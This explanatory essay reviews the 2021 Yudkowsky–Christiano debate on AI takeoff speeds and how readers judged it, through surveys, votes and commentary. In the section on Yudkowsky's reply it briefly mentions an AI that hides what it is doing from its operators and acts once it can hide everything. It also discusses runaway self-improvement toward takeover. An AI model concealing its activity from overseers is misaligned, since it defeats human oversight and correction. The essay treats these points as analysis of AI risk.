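# How readers judged the 2021 Yudkowsky–Christiano debate on AI takeoff speeds

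## What Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about, and what was published

In the autumn of 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent researchers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in an online chat about AI takeoff, the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from modest to overwhelming. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, in which AI has very large economic effects years before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky expected a fast one, in which AI goes from limited effects to overwhelming power with little visible transition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, published the chat logs between November 2021 and February 2022. Readers have since judged the debate in surveys, essays, forecasts and bets.

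"Slow" is a misleading word here because it does not mean far off. Christiano claims that AI will matter a great deal before it becomes overwhelming, and that the upheaval therefore starts earlier relative to the end point. The LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* urges people to stop using the term because newcomers will predictably take it to mean longer timelines.

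Yudkowsky and Christiano both think that failing at alignment, the problem of getting a powerful AI to pursue the aims its builders intend, could end in human extinction. They disagreed about what the years before such an AI would look like.

### From Hanson to Christiano

In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky set out to build a community of people aware of the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think as broadly as humans do. He succeeded, which amazed the reporter Cade Metz, as one of the people Metz spoke with recalls in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*. Christiano came to the subject later, worked on alignment at OpenAI, and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center in 2021.

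Yudkowsky had already debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 over whether AI would improve gradually across many separate fields or break away all at once. As Yudkowsky tells it in the first log of the 2021 series, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, Hanson thought developers would have to train AI on many specific domains, with little carrying over between them. Yudkowsky had answered that people have a visual cortex but can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". By 2021 he thought events had gone even further in his direction than he had predicted, because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator, had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than he had expected. This is Yudkowsky's own account, and Christiano did not accept that it counted against gradualism in general.

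Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds", published in February 2018, took up some of Hanson's arguments and added others. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander describes Christiano as taking over from Hanson in arguing for a gradual takeoff. He adds that this position is relative, since Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

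Yudkowsky first replied to the essay at length on 14 September 2021, at the request of Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. He spent the late afternoon and evening posting section-by-section comments in a Discord channel. Christiano joined at 22:15, and the two continued until just after midnight. *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021) records the exchange. Most of what readers later judged, including the tone, starts with this record. Yudkowsky compared the essay to one more bucket from an infinite well of slow-takeoff arguments and admitted that he was not replying calmly: "I am tired. I have lost a lot of hope."

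### Christiano's case

Christiano starts from the observation that, in engineering, a slightly worse version of a valuable thing usually comes first. He concludes that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have a slightly less intelligent one that is worth nearly as much, in money and in military power. He also argues from incentives. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum would have bought an AI that could merely transform the world, and its owner would have had six months of enormous profits, so he concludes that someone will already have built it.

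Christiano applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps to produce the next. Yudkowsky and others call a runaway version of this "foom". Christiano doesn't deny that the feedback exists, but he argues that AI will overtake human researchers when the two are about equally fast, so the process will begin at roughly the pace people had already reached. In the follow-up of 20–21 September, *Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), he sketched the sequence he would expect even if AI and humans worked entirely separately: successive doublings of AI output take a year each while people are in charge, then six months, then three. He also guessed that the time an AI would need to foom unaided halves about every year. If so, an AI that could foom in a day would arrive years after one that could foom in a month, and the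 earlier AI would have foomed first.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, looks like a counterexample to Christiano's view because it succeeded sooner than most people expected. Christiano answered that very few people had been spending money on Go, so a large laboratory could far surpass the work of lone programmers. From the playing-strength figures, he first estimated that DeepMind's best Go system was about five years ahead of the nearest competition. He then corrected this to about ten years ahead of schedule and granted that ten is a lot bigger than five. The concession does little damage to his case if the rest of his picture holds, because he expected trillions of dollars to have gone into AI by the time it mattered, and nobody surprises an industry of that size the way DeepMind surprised Go programmers. But his case then depends heavily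 on that money being there and being spent in the right place.

### The doubling test

Christiano gave "slow" takeoff a testable definition, predicting that world output will double within some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

Output doubles in four years if it grows about 19% a year, and in one year if it grows 100%. During the session Christiano put the current growth rate at 3 to 4%, at which output takes about 18 to 23 years to double. Even the four-year doubling in the test for a "slow" takeoff therefore describes an economy unlike any on record.

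The result of the test depends on how sharply growth accelerates. If an economy growing at 4% a year has its growth rate double annually, to 8%, 16%, 32%, 64% and 128%, the four years from 8% to 64% multiply output by about 2.7. The four-year doubling therefore comes first and Christiano wins, even though the economy went from ordinary growth to more than doubling every year in only five years. If the rate instead triples annually, from 4% to 12%, 36% and 108%, the four years before the last one multiply output by only about 1.65, and the takeoff counts as fast.

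Yudkowsky was willing to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as the latter. But he thought the wording didn't capture his view. Christiano had described the fast scenario as growth jumping from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% until everyone died, with no year of 3,000%, and he found it alien to care about output figures. Forecasters later adopted the test despite his objections.

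### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that some quantity always changes continuously, but denies that its effects must be continuous too. He says that an almost critical nuclear pile existed one hour before the first critical one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower.

His clearest example is the neutron multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in one generation of a chain reaction for each neutron in the generation before. It can rise slowly from 0.999 to 1.001, a change of 0.2 per cent. Over 10,000 generations, the first value divides the number of neutrons by about 22,000, and the second multiplies it by about 22,000. If AI that improves AI works like this, "mediocre at self-improvement" may come only a month or an hour before "great at self-improvement", while Christiano's position requires a gap of years.

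Thresholds can also depend on an AI's surroundings. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that can hide everything is free to act. Yudkowsky also argued that having most of the ingredients of a success does not bring most of its impact. He asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, or the precursor that came a year before Bitcoin and carried a tenth of its transactions. He relied most on the example of chimpanzees, which share most of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet.

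Yudkowsky also thinks regulation keeps most improvements out of the modern economy. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time goes to getting permission to sell it. Cars that drive themselves well in 99% of situations are worth almost nothing if nobody is allowed to build a city around them. Weaker AI could therefore be impressive without changing the trend in world output, until an AI can bypass the bureaucracy altogether.

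Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who joined the follow-up, replied that explosive growth would start in chips, data centres, factories, solar panels, mining equipment and software, where customers and regulators interfere less. Nobody, they said, expected it to start in houses and hospitals. Cotra pointed out that Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its own chips. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point, saying that if output rose by only 10% because chip production had quadrupled from 2.5% of the economy, that sounded to him like part of a foom story.

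On 15 September, the day after he first commented on the essay, Yudkowsky had also challenged Christiano's argument from investment. "Takeoff Speeds" assumes, he said, that everybody will know which path leads to AGI and will already be spending on it. He argued that a good deal of technology has come from a small part of a large field, where few people were looking. Even if a trillion dollars were going into AI research, that would not show that anyone had spent even a hundred million on the part that turned out to matter. Christiano thought the roadmap was becoming clearer every year and the big surprises rarer. Both relied mainly on their own readings of the history of technology, which differed sharply. In Christiano's view, AI would be like computers, aeroplanes, trains and nearly everything else, and Yudkowsky was predicting another atomic bomb.

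### What hung on the answer

For people working on AI safety, the speed of takeoff determines who will do the work and when. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) argues that in a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so the people who already worry about it should expect to do most of the alignment research themselves. In a slow takeoff, it argues, many alignment problems will first appear in ordinary commercial systems, and companies will assign their own staff to them. The people who worried early then do better to look ahead and choose problems where their effort will still make a difference.

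Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, guessed that a slow takeoff might lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before, because society would see the problem coming. It would also leave time for each result to build on the last. They also thought a slow takeoff was more likely to end with many actors holding powerful AI at once, since competitors would have time to release rival systems.

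*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that in a slow takeoff, the world may change so much before superhuman AI arrives that policies and institutions designed today will be irrelevant by the time anyone needs them. Foundational work might keep its value, as might having people who have practised thinking about such problems. The practical choice is between preparing in advance, which a fast takeoff favours, and being in a position to steer institutions as events unfold.

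Both debaters gave takeoff speed limited weight as a measure of danger. Christiano thought the risk from misaligned AI was nearly independent of takeoff speed, though he agreed that a fast takeoff makes advance preparation more useful. Yudkowsky wrote "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES" after granting that somebody might make a lot of money by deploying a superhuman translator six months before the end.

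### Two hours looking for a bet

Christiano opened the live exchange by saying he would be happy to put bets about 2025 on the record. He objected that Yudkowsky kept claiming events had surprised gradualists, which Christiano thought no one could claim without having stated their own predictions beforehand. The two men spent much of the next two hours looking for something they could both make a numerical prediction about.

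Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a bet about Codex, OpenAI's new program for writing code. Christiano expected it to earn perhaps under $10 million a year at first and then double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if it stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. He offered to bet that its revenue would not follow Christiano's curve. Christiano thought this unworkable because he was hardly more surprised than Yudkowsky when a product failed to make money, whereas jumps in value would surprise him. They could not find a way to measure whether an income curve is "jumpy".

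Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a bet about the chip maker Nvidia. Christiano predicted that rivals would reduce its profit margin and that its shares would fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast, so Christiano's bet would have been against the stock market.

The most promising candidate for a bet was whether world output would grow by 10% in some year before the end of the world. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude rebounds from a pandemic, and said that if AI clearly caused such growth, he would agree that it looked like the beginning of what he called "Paul's Prophecy". Christiano pointed out that, while such growth would vindicate him, its absence could vindicate Yudkowsky only once the world had ended.

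By then Christiano had found out why this was so hard. He had assumed that someone who expects a world-ending AI to come out of nowhere must also expect hugely profitable AI products to appear the same way. Yudkowsky did not, because he expected regulation to block them. So they could not use revenue, their one general measure, and their remaining disagreement was about thresholds and might never show before the end of the world. Christiano accepted this, but said that a worldview with no distinctive predictions should not later get credit for great ones. That condition is fair, and it also applies to readers who score the debate from later news. The two agreed to formalise something another time, and later that autumn they settled on one wager, about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

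### The logs as readers got them

MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) announced the series as "relatively unedited and raw". The introduction to the first log explains that the transcripts are a complete record of several Discord channels. According to the series page, *2021 MIRI Conversations*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited and posted them. He and his helpers corrected typos and a few confusing sentences, moved some messages for clarity and sometimes merged channels. They removed nothing of substance except the names of people who did not want to appear. So although Yudkowsky's employer, MIRI, published the debate, readers could check its summaries against the full text. For example, MIRI's index to the series gives Christiano's view as the claim that we "already essentially have AGI tech", which is blunter than anything he typed on 14 September. The index also calls the two views "soft"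 and "hard" takeoff, older names for slow and fast.

The same index lists twelve chat logs in three parts, along with two essays about a separate forecasting method. The logs in the middle of the series, and one before them, are about takeoff. The rest cover how hard alignment is, what an AI would have to do to prevent catastrophe, and whether governments would cope. Besides Yudkowsky, Christiano and Cotra, the participants in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* include Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and Ngo, who had moved to OpenAI by the time the logs came out. A reader who wanted only the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano had to follow it through five or six logs and many interruptions.

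Going by the date in MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022), the last posts went up on 28 February 2022. Several of the speakers answered questions on LessWrong that Wednesday. In that thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations: AMA / Discussion* (2022), one reader reported that the site's word count for the whole series was 198,846, compared it to a decent-sized novel, and asked whether anyone planned to invest in summaries. Ben Pace, who was considering making a small book of the series, said he would mainly shorten the discussion of bets between Christiano and Yudkowsky, which he said had "felt super long" and was not all worth reading.

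In a note at the start of the first log, Yudkowsky wrote that such a sprawling dialogue would probably spread mostly through other people's summaries, some of which had already gotten things wrong. He asked the people writing them to say only that he had replied such-and-such, not that this was his main reply. He explained that what he says to people depends on where each of them gets stuck, and that guesses about which point he thinks is central are often wrong.

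## The survey of readers in November 2021

In November 2021 Rafael Harth, a LessWrong reader, posted a link to a short survey in the comments under the transcript of 14 September. Respondents rated their agreement on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky), both before and after reading the post. Harth wanted to know how far the post had changed people's minds, because that might show whether more such discussions would be valuable. Thirty-five people answered, and Harth reported the results under Yudkowsky and Christiano's log. The two speakers had hardly changed their views, but readers moved towards Yudkowsky on average, with the mean rising from 5.2 to 6.06 and the median from 5 to 7. Scott Alexander later cited the survey in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

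Harth's summary at first mislabeled the ends of the scale, giving 1 for Yudkowsky and 9 for Christiano. This led Edouard Harris, another reader, to suggest that Harth had drawn his conclusion backwards. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the form itself put Christiano at 1, so the conclusion was right and only the labels in the summary were wrong. Harth corrected them. Respondents had seen the right labels, so the mistake didn't affect their answers.

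### What the averages can show

The mean rose by about 0.86 of a point, or 30 points in total across 35 people. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise. It is significant at the usual 5% level as long as the standard deviation of the individual shifts is below about 2.5 points, which allows for wide variation between respondents on a nine-point scale.

The median moved more than twice as far as the mean, so "from 5 to 7" overstates the average respondent's change. A median of 7 means at least 18 of the 35 respondents ended at 7 or higher. Given the mean, the other 17 must have averaged about 5 or less. A large minority therefore finished the transcript undecided or on Christiano's side.

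Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, had predicted in the same comment section that the dialogue would polarise the community. He thought Yudkowsky came across as angry and uncharitable in places. He expected people who already disliked Yudkowsky or his views to like them less, and the gap between them and Yudkowsky's admirers to grow. The averages can't show whether this happened. Thirty readers who each moved one point towards Yudkowsky would account for the whole change, but so would twenty who moved two points towards him and ten who moved one point away. If those twenty had started on Yudkowsky's side and the ten on Christiano's, the two sides' views would have moved further apart. Telling these cases apart requires the individual answers, which Harth linked below the averages. The form did not ask how readers felt about Yudkowsky, so the survey can't test that half of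 the prediction.

### Who answered, and how

One commenter wondered about the effect of selecting for people who read the third post in a series of MIRI conversations to the end, look at the comments and click links in them. This is a serious problem, because readers who found Yudkowsky's tone unbearable had every reason to stop before reaching the form, which would leave mainly people who could put up with him. Yudkowsky also founded the forum, LessWrong. But the respondents' average starting point was 5.2, almost exactly in the middle of the scale, so they didn't see themselves as his partisans.

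The "before" rating is also less reliable than its name suggests. The survey appeared below the transcript, so most respondents must have given both ratings after reading, relying on memory for the first. People often remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were, which would shrink the reported change. But asking for both ratings can also encourage people to report a difference, which would inflate it.

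The survey had no control group, and in the transcript Yudkowsky did most of the arguing while Christiano mostly looked for bets. A fairer test would have given some readers this transcript and others a long critique by Christiano of something Yudkowsky had written. If both groups had moved towards the critic's view, the survey would have been measuring the effect of reading a long argument, regardless of its merits.

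### Readers disagree about the result

Kokotajlo first said he had not expected these results, but when another reader asked what had surprised him, he said he didn't think he had been very surprised. His prediction had mainly been about polarisation. He would have guessed that the average would stay about the same, or move slightly towards Christiano if it moved at all. Another commenter couldn't see why it would move towards Christiano, since he had made almost no arguments and Yudkowsky had made lots. That is a little unfair to Christiano, because Yudkowsky's comments quote Christiano's essay throughout, but it is a plausible explanation of the shift.

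One commenter replied that Yudkowsky had done worse than expected. The commenter had hoped for calm, well-explained rebuttals, and imagined readers who mostly agreed with Christiano feeling confirmed in their views. Someone else in the thread was astonished by this, and asked who had known three days earlier that Yudkowsky would answer with a long list of examples that hadn't looked like continuous progress at the time.

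One commenter then counted eight examples in the list: humans and chimpanzees, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, AlphaGo, the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2, GPT-3, the transformer design GPT-3 is built on, and Google's specialised AI chips. The commenter had already seen the first two in Christiano's essay, and probably the aeroplane elsewhere. The others plausibly did look like continuous progress, in the sense that someone who compared past results with past effort, and then checked the current level of effort, could have predicted them. The commenter had expected Yudkowsky to make a different case, with more about recursive self-improvement or some core of intelligence that current systems lack.

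Readers disagreed about how much of the transcript was new, which matters for judging the survey because a person who already knew the examples had little reason to change their mind. The reader who had been floored reported a much better sense of Yudkowsky's perspective, and singled out his claim that AI progress usually surprises people even when someone can draw a trend line through it afterwards. The same reader admitted that they would have learned much of this by reading Yudkowsky's earlier paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* more carefully. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought the post should be a big update for many people because some of them hadn't known that Yudkowsky still believed in a fast takeoff.

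Kokotajlo described himself as "much more on Team Yud". He thought Yudkowsky could write a far more convincing rebuttal with more effort, and that this one mostly repeated the earlier paper and the 2008 debate with Hanson. But he also suspected that he was confusing the points he cared about with the points Yudkowsky needed to make. The survey strengthened that suspicion and changed his mind about what persuades people, though not about takeoff.

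Some readers found the post too confusing to be useful. One respondent called it "incredibly confusing" and said it hadn't really changed their views, because they still couldn't state Yudkowsky's model or how it differed from Christiano's. Another suggested that the speakers should have begun with what they agreed on. Such confusion was one drawback of MIRI's decision to publish the logs almost unedited.

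### Conservation of expected evidence

One commenter attributed the shift to most people's failure to obey conservation of expected evidence. The commenter wrote that people predictably move towards a thesis after reading a book that argues for it, when they should have allowed in advance for the arguments they hadn't yet heard.

Yudkowsky had coined the name himself, in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Take a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up. The rule is:

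P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

A person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely they are to end up with each. Anyone who expects, on average, to become more confident already has reason to be more confident now. Yudkowsky's example is that the witch-hunters whom the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631 broke this rule. They took both a wicked life and a virtuous life as proof of guilt, reasoning that witches try to appear virtuous.

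Suppose a reader gives Yudkowsky's view a 40% chance before opening the transcript. She thinks he is 80% likely to make a good case, which would raise her estimate to 45%. A poor case must then lower it to 20%, because 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 20 = 40. If she knows a poor case would lower it only to 38%, her expected estimate after reading is 43.6%, and she should have held roughly that estimate before she started.

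The comment was slightly wrong to say that such a reader should have a 50/50 chance of moving either way. The Alignment Forum's reference entry, also called *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, explains that the rule covers the size of updates as well as their direction, so a likely small update one way can balance an unlikely large update the other way. The reader in the example can therefore expect to become more persuaded four times out of five without making any error.

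Harth's survey cannot show whether its respondents broke the rule. All 35 had read the same transcript, and if it was better than they had expected, they should all have moved towards Yudkowsky. A breach would be visible only across many texts, if readers kept moving towards whichever side was arguing.

Scott Alexander had come closer to testing that five years earlier. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), he compared people who read one of several long essays on the risks of AI with a control group. The essays moved overall opinion by about half a point on a ten-point scale, with no major differences between them, and it made little difference whether readers already knew the subject. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. These results resemble what the comment described, although the essays may all have been better than readers expected. Harth asked for opinions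 only once, so some of the 0.86 he measured may have faded by the end of the year.

### Two beliefs in one head

Another commenter in the thread distinguished a person's own model, which is what they conclude from the arguments they can weigh themselves, from their all-things-considered belief, which also allows for other people's judgement and for arguments they haven't heard. The commenter argued that the transcript should have moved a careful reader's model towards Yudkowsky, because it contained new arguments with some force. But it should have moved their all-things-considered belief away from him, because the commenter would have expected something even more convincing.

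This is coherent, though it sounds paradoxical. A reader might give Yudkowsky's view a 30% chance of being right based on the arguments they know, but 40% overall because thoughtful people hold it and presumably have better reasons that the reader hasn't heard. Hearing those reasons could raise the first figure to 35% and, if they are weaker than expected, lower the second to 37%.

In *Updating on Bad Arguments*, guive argues that a bad argument should lower a listener's belief in its conclusion if the listener thought a good one might be coming, and that the drop should be larger the likelier a good one seemed. A poor argument about the evolution of cephalopods is therefore stronger evidence against its conclusion when it comes from the world expert than when it comes from a layman known to argue badly. Few people had thought about the subject for longer than Yudkowsky, so a disappointing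 case from him should lower readers' belief in fast takeoff a lot. But he was tired and typing comments into a chat channel, and it would have been odd to expect his best work there.

Harth's form asked only about "agreement", so respondents could report either what their own model implied or their considered opinion. Some who reported moving towards Yudkowsky may have been describing their model, while their considered opinion stayed the same or moved towards Christiano.

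One reader thought Yudkowsky seemed to be avoiding bets and making his theory unfalsifiable instead of showing its weak points, and that someone confident and correct would not behave this way. The reader had mostly expected this and so updated little, which is roughly the right way to treat expected evidence. The charge is harsh, since Yudkowsky had offered that night to bet against Christiano's revenue curve for Codex, but he did have few forecasts of his own.

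### The 2011 vote at Jane Street

Ten years earlier, an audience had voted on a similar question, with the opposite result. In June 2011, Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. Hanson reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) that the vote was 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky before the debate and 33 to 32 for Hanson after it.

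This vote had two advantages over Harth's survey. The audience stated its opinion before hearing the speakers, so nobody had to recall it later, and both men argued their case. But Hanson "won" only because he lost seven votes while Yudkowsky lost thirteen. Yudkowsky's share of the votes cast fell from 53% to 49%, which is a small change given that there were 20 fewer votes in the second count (65, down from 85).

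Readers of Hanson's post argued about those 20. One doubted that anybody could name a winner with so many votes missing. Another pointed out that, according to the recording, the missing voters had become undecided. If so, the evening mainly made people less sure, which would have appeared on Harth's scale as a move towards 5, indistinguishable from a move towards the other speaker.

Hanson made little of his victory. He had "won" an earlier debate against the economist Bryan Caplan in the same way, cutting Caplan's lead from 42–10 to 25–20, and remarked that contrarians usually win such debates. A commenter suggested that this is because most people have never heard the actual arguments for the contrarian position. In 2021 Yudkowsky's arguments were the less familiar ones, since Christiano's essay had circulated for more than three years without a proper reply from MIRI. If Hanson was right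 about contrarians, Yudkowsky stood to gain from the debate.

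## Scott Alexander's 2022 essay and its verdict

Harth's respondents had worked through a raw chat log. On 4 April 2022, Scott Alexander published *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, which gave later readers an easier introduction to the debate. The essay followed similar pieces on Yudkowsky's disagreements with Ngo and Cotra. One reader, who later summarised another of the MIRI conversations, first came across them through this essay and found it very clear, but found the logs hard to decipher.

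Alexander had followed Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson as a new reader. He spoke to Christiano before publishing the essay but mentions no conversation with Yudkowsky.

### One exchange made out of several

Alexander says that the real story is scattered over several blog posts and chat logs, and that he will tell it as if it had all happened at once. His readers therefore see texts written years apart as a direct exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky. The exchange on self-improvement draws first on a paper Yudkowsky wrote in 2013, then on Christiano's essay of February 2018, and finally on Yudkowsky's comments of September 2021.

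Alexander also sorted the arguments, classing regulation and the possibility that an AI will hide its abilities as "contingent" disagreements, about outside circumstances that could keep smooth progress from showing up on a graph. Yudkowsky raised both points in the 14 September log (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) while attacking Christiano's inference from "nearly as good a design" to "nearly as large an effect". Alexander's arrangement is easier to follow, but it makes the two points seem less central than they were for Yudkowsky.

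Christiano had given few specifics, so Alexander added a graph of British output on which the Industrial Revolution is hardly visible, and pointed to collections of gradual inventions compiled by the blogger Nintil and the researcher Katja Grace. He also supported Yudkowsky's case with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a third-tier journal, but its rise from 66 to 200 changes everything in society, even though the rate of progress is the same.

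Alexander introduces the live conversation late in the essay, saying that Yudkowsky and Christiano had been taking potshots from a distance until someone finally got them into the same chat room. In fact, Yudkowsky had posted most of the potshots earlier the same day. Alexander found the session "kind of disappointing" because both men were on their best behaviour, "by which I mean boring", and he gives it only a few paragraphs. He mentions their later bet on the mathematics olympiad, but hadn't followed how it connected to the rest.

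### The chimpanzees

Alexander discusses the chimpanzee example at length. He says the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human. The first increase changed little, but the second produced a species that took over the world. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-2. Alexander suggests that most increases of that size might bring modest gains until one produces an AI that conquers the world.

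Alexander tries to turn this into a timetable. Chimpanzees and humans are about 7 million years apart, which is 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. AI research, which he dates from 1955, was 67 years old, and 1.4% of that is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI could hardly double world output, so going from there to human level in a year would count as a fast takeoff. Alexander calls the comparison very unlikely and forced. One commenter asked why AI should begin with a conference in the 1950s and not with Euclid's algorithm. The timetable is very weak evidence, because counting from Euclid, some 2,300 years ago, makes the same 1.4% equal to 32 years, which is more than enough time for a four-year doubling.

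Christiano's answer to the chimpanzee argument was that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology or science. Simple changes could have made them much better at both, but nothing was pushing evolution to find those changes. People building AI will be trying to make it useful, he argued, so they won't miss such easy improvements. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but has no sales department. When the chief executive finally starts one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would never have gone so long without one.

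Alexander then quotes Yudkowsky partly granting the point, since the curve should look at least somewhat different when people are selecting for general ability. He takes Yudkowsky to be saying that everyone should stop using analogies and reason about how AI will work inside. Alexander is "sort of okay with this", but thinks Yudkowsky should then stop bringing up chimpanzees. Alexander says Christiano convinced him not to give them much weight.

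Alexander left out Yudkowsky's fuller answer. The passage he quotes was a comment on Christiano's one-line summary of the argument. In the log, *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, Yudkowsky goes on to address the argument itself. He wrote that natural selection works by adding genes, and not too many of them. If adding a few genes to a chimpanzee's opened up so many new domains at once, then there are designs in which a small change brings very broad ability, whatever evolution was selecting for. By this argument, Christiano's view requires AI developers to miss every such design until shallower systems have doubled the world economy.

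This argument treats chimpanzees as evidence about which designs are possible. The story of the sales department doesn't refute it, but the argument doesn't settle the timing either. Yudkowsky conceded that current training methods reach some domains by a shallower route, somewhat closer to the path Christiano describes. Still, anyone who read only Alexander's essay would think Yudkowsky had less to say on this point than he did.

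A commenter under the essay thought the example of humans and chimpanzees favoured Christiano anyway. The commenter argued that not much of interest happened for 6.98 million years after the two lineages split. Then, about 20,000 years ago, people began inventing things more often, and the pace rose gradually from there, so anyone keeping track would have noticed something unusual long before nuclear weapons. That is a fair reading of human history, but on Alexander's conversion, 20,000 years of evolution correspond to about one day of AI research. Whether the example is reassuring depends on which timescale AI will follow, and the comparison with chimpanzees can't establish that.

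### Reference class tennis

Alexander borrows the phrase "reference class tennis" for an argument in which people trade competing analogies. In his parody, one side says AI will be slow because it is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, and the other says it will be fast because it is an invention like the atomic bomb. He thinks both men tried hard to avoid this game and neither entirely succeeded. Yudkowsky returned to his usual cases, from Bitcoin to AlphaGo, and Christiano to chess engines, computers, ships and world output. Alexander adds that Yudkowsky had listed most of these cases in 2013 and had concluded then that they contradicted each other too much to decide anything.

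Alexander had written that the world went from having no nuclear bomb to having one without any "slightly worse nuke" in between. One commenter replied that the first atomic bombs did about as much damage as a large conventional raid, and that the firebombing of Tokyo did more than the bomb on Hiroshima. By this account, it took another twelve years of improvements in bombs and delivery systems before anyone could end civilisation. This is a good objection to Alexander's wording, but it is weaker against the example Yudkowsky used in the log, the first nuclear pile to go critical, because a pile either sustains its reaction or doesn't. However, the pile changed nothing outside its squash court that day, so crossing the physical threshold did not bring a matching jump in effects.

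Another commenter objected to Alexander's line that the Wright brothers invented the first plane that could fly at all, arguing that earlier machines had flown a bit, petrol engines and wing designs already existed, and the brothers really solved control. Someone replied that solving the one remaining problem still changed the world, and that the Second World War would have been unrecognisable without aircraft. Neither disputed the other's history, but they disagreed about whether to look at the parts of an invention or at its consequences.

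One commenter wanted rationalists to stop using analogies altogether and to react to them as they would to someone saying "you only think that because you're dumb", but someone replied that this comparison was itself an analogy.

### Evidence of a cliff

Alexander thinks that recursive self-improvement is where Yudkowsky most wanted to take the discussion. He quotes an argument from the 2013 paper against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor density, to carry on unchanged after the arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky asked whether minds running a million times as fast as ours would still need a year and a half for each doubling. Divided by a million, a year and a half is 47 seconds. (Alexander's own figure, 0.000015 years, is ten times too long.)

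Alexander allows that other inputs would become the limit well before then, and one commenter pointed to chip manufacturing. A new chip takes about a month to go through its chemical processes, so even a designer who understands every result instantly can learn from only one round of chips a month. The same commenter said that each new generation of chips used to take 1.5 years and now takes 3.5, even though thousands of clever people work on the problem with ever better computers. This is strong evidence against 47 seconds, but it has little bearing on an AI that improves its own software on the chips it already has.

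The comparison with a nuclear pile confused Alexander. He could see nothing that an AI loses the way a pile loses neutrons, so any AI that can consistently improve itself seemed to him "critical" already. He prefers to imagine that Elon Musk replaces his brain with an equally capable computer, becomes immortal and retires to tinker with his own algorithms. If Musk's first breakthrough takes a year and raises his IQ by one point, the second might take longer, because he has used up the easiest idea, or less time, because he is slightly cleverer.

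That example does contain a threshold like the one in the pile. Say that each breakthrough takes *r* times as long as the one before:

total time = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … years

If *r* is 1.1, the fiftieth breakthrough takes 107 years, and Musk has more or less stalled. If *r* is 0.9, the entire infinite series takes ten years. The threshold is exactly 1, as it is for Yudkowsky's neutrons. But at 0.9 the first ten breakthroughs still take six and a half years, so anybody watching gets years of warning. Crossing the threshold gives a fast takeoff only if the breakthroughs also come quickly. A nuclear pile can run away quickly because a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second.

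Alexander guesses at why Yudkowsky thinks they would. An AI as clever as Musk could run on more hardware with slightly better algorithms the next day, and be twice as clever long before Musk had his first idea. A mind far above average can also make discoveries very fast. Alexander suggests that if only people of average intelligence had ever done mathematics, Terence Tao could advance it by centuries in a very short time.

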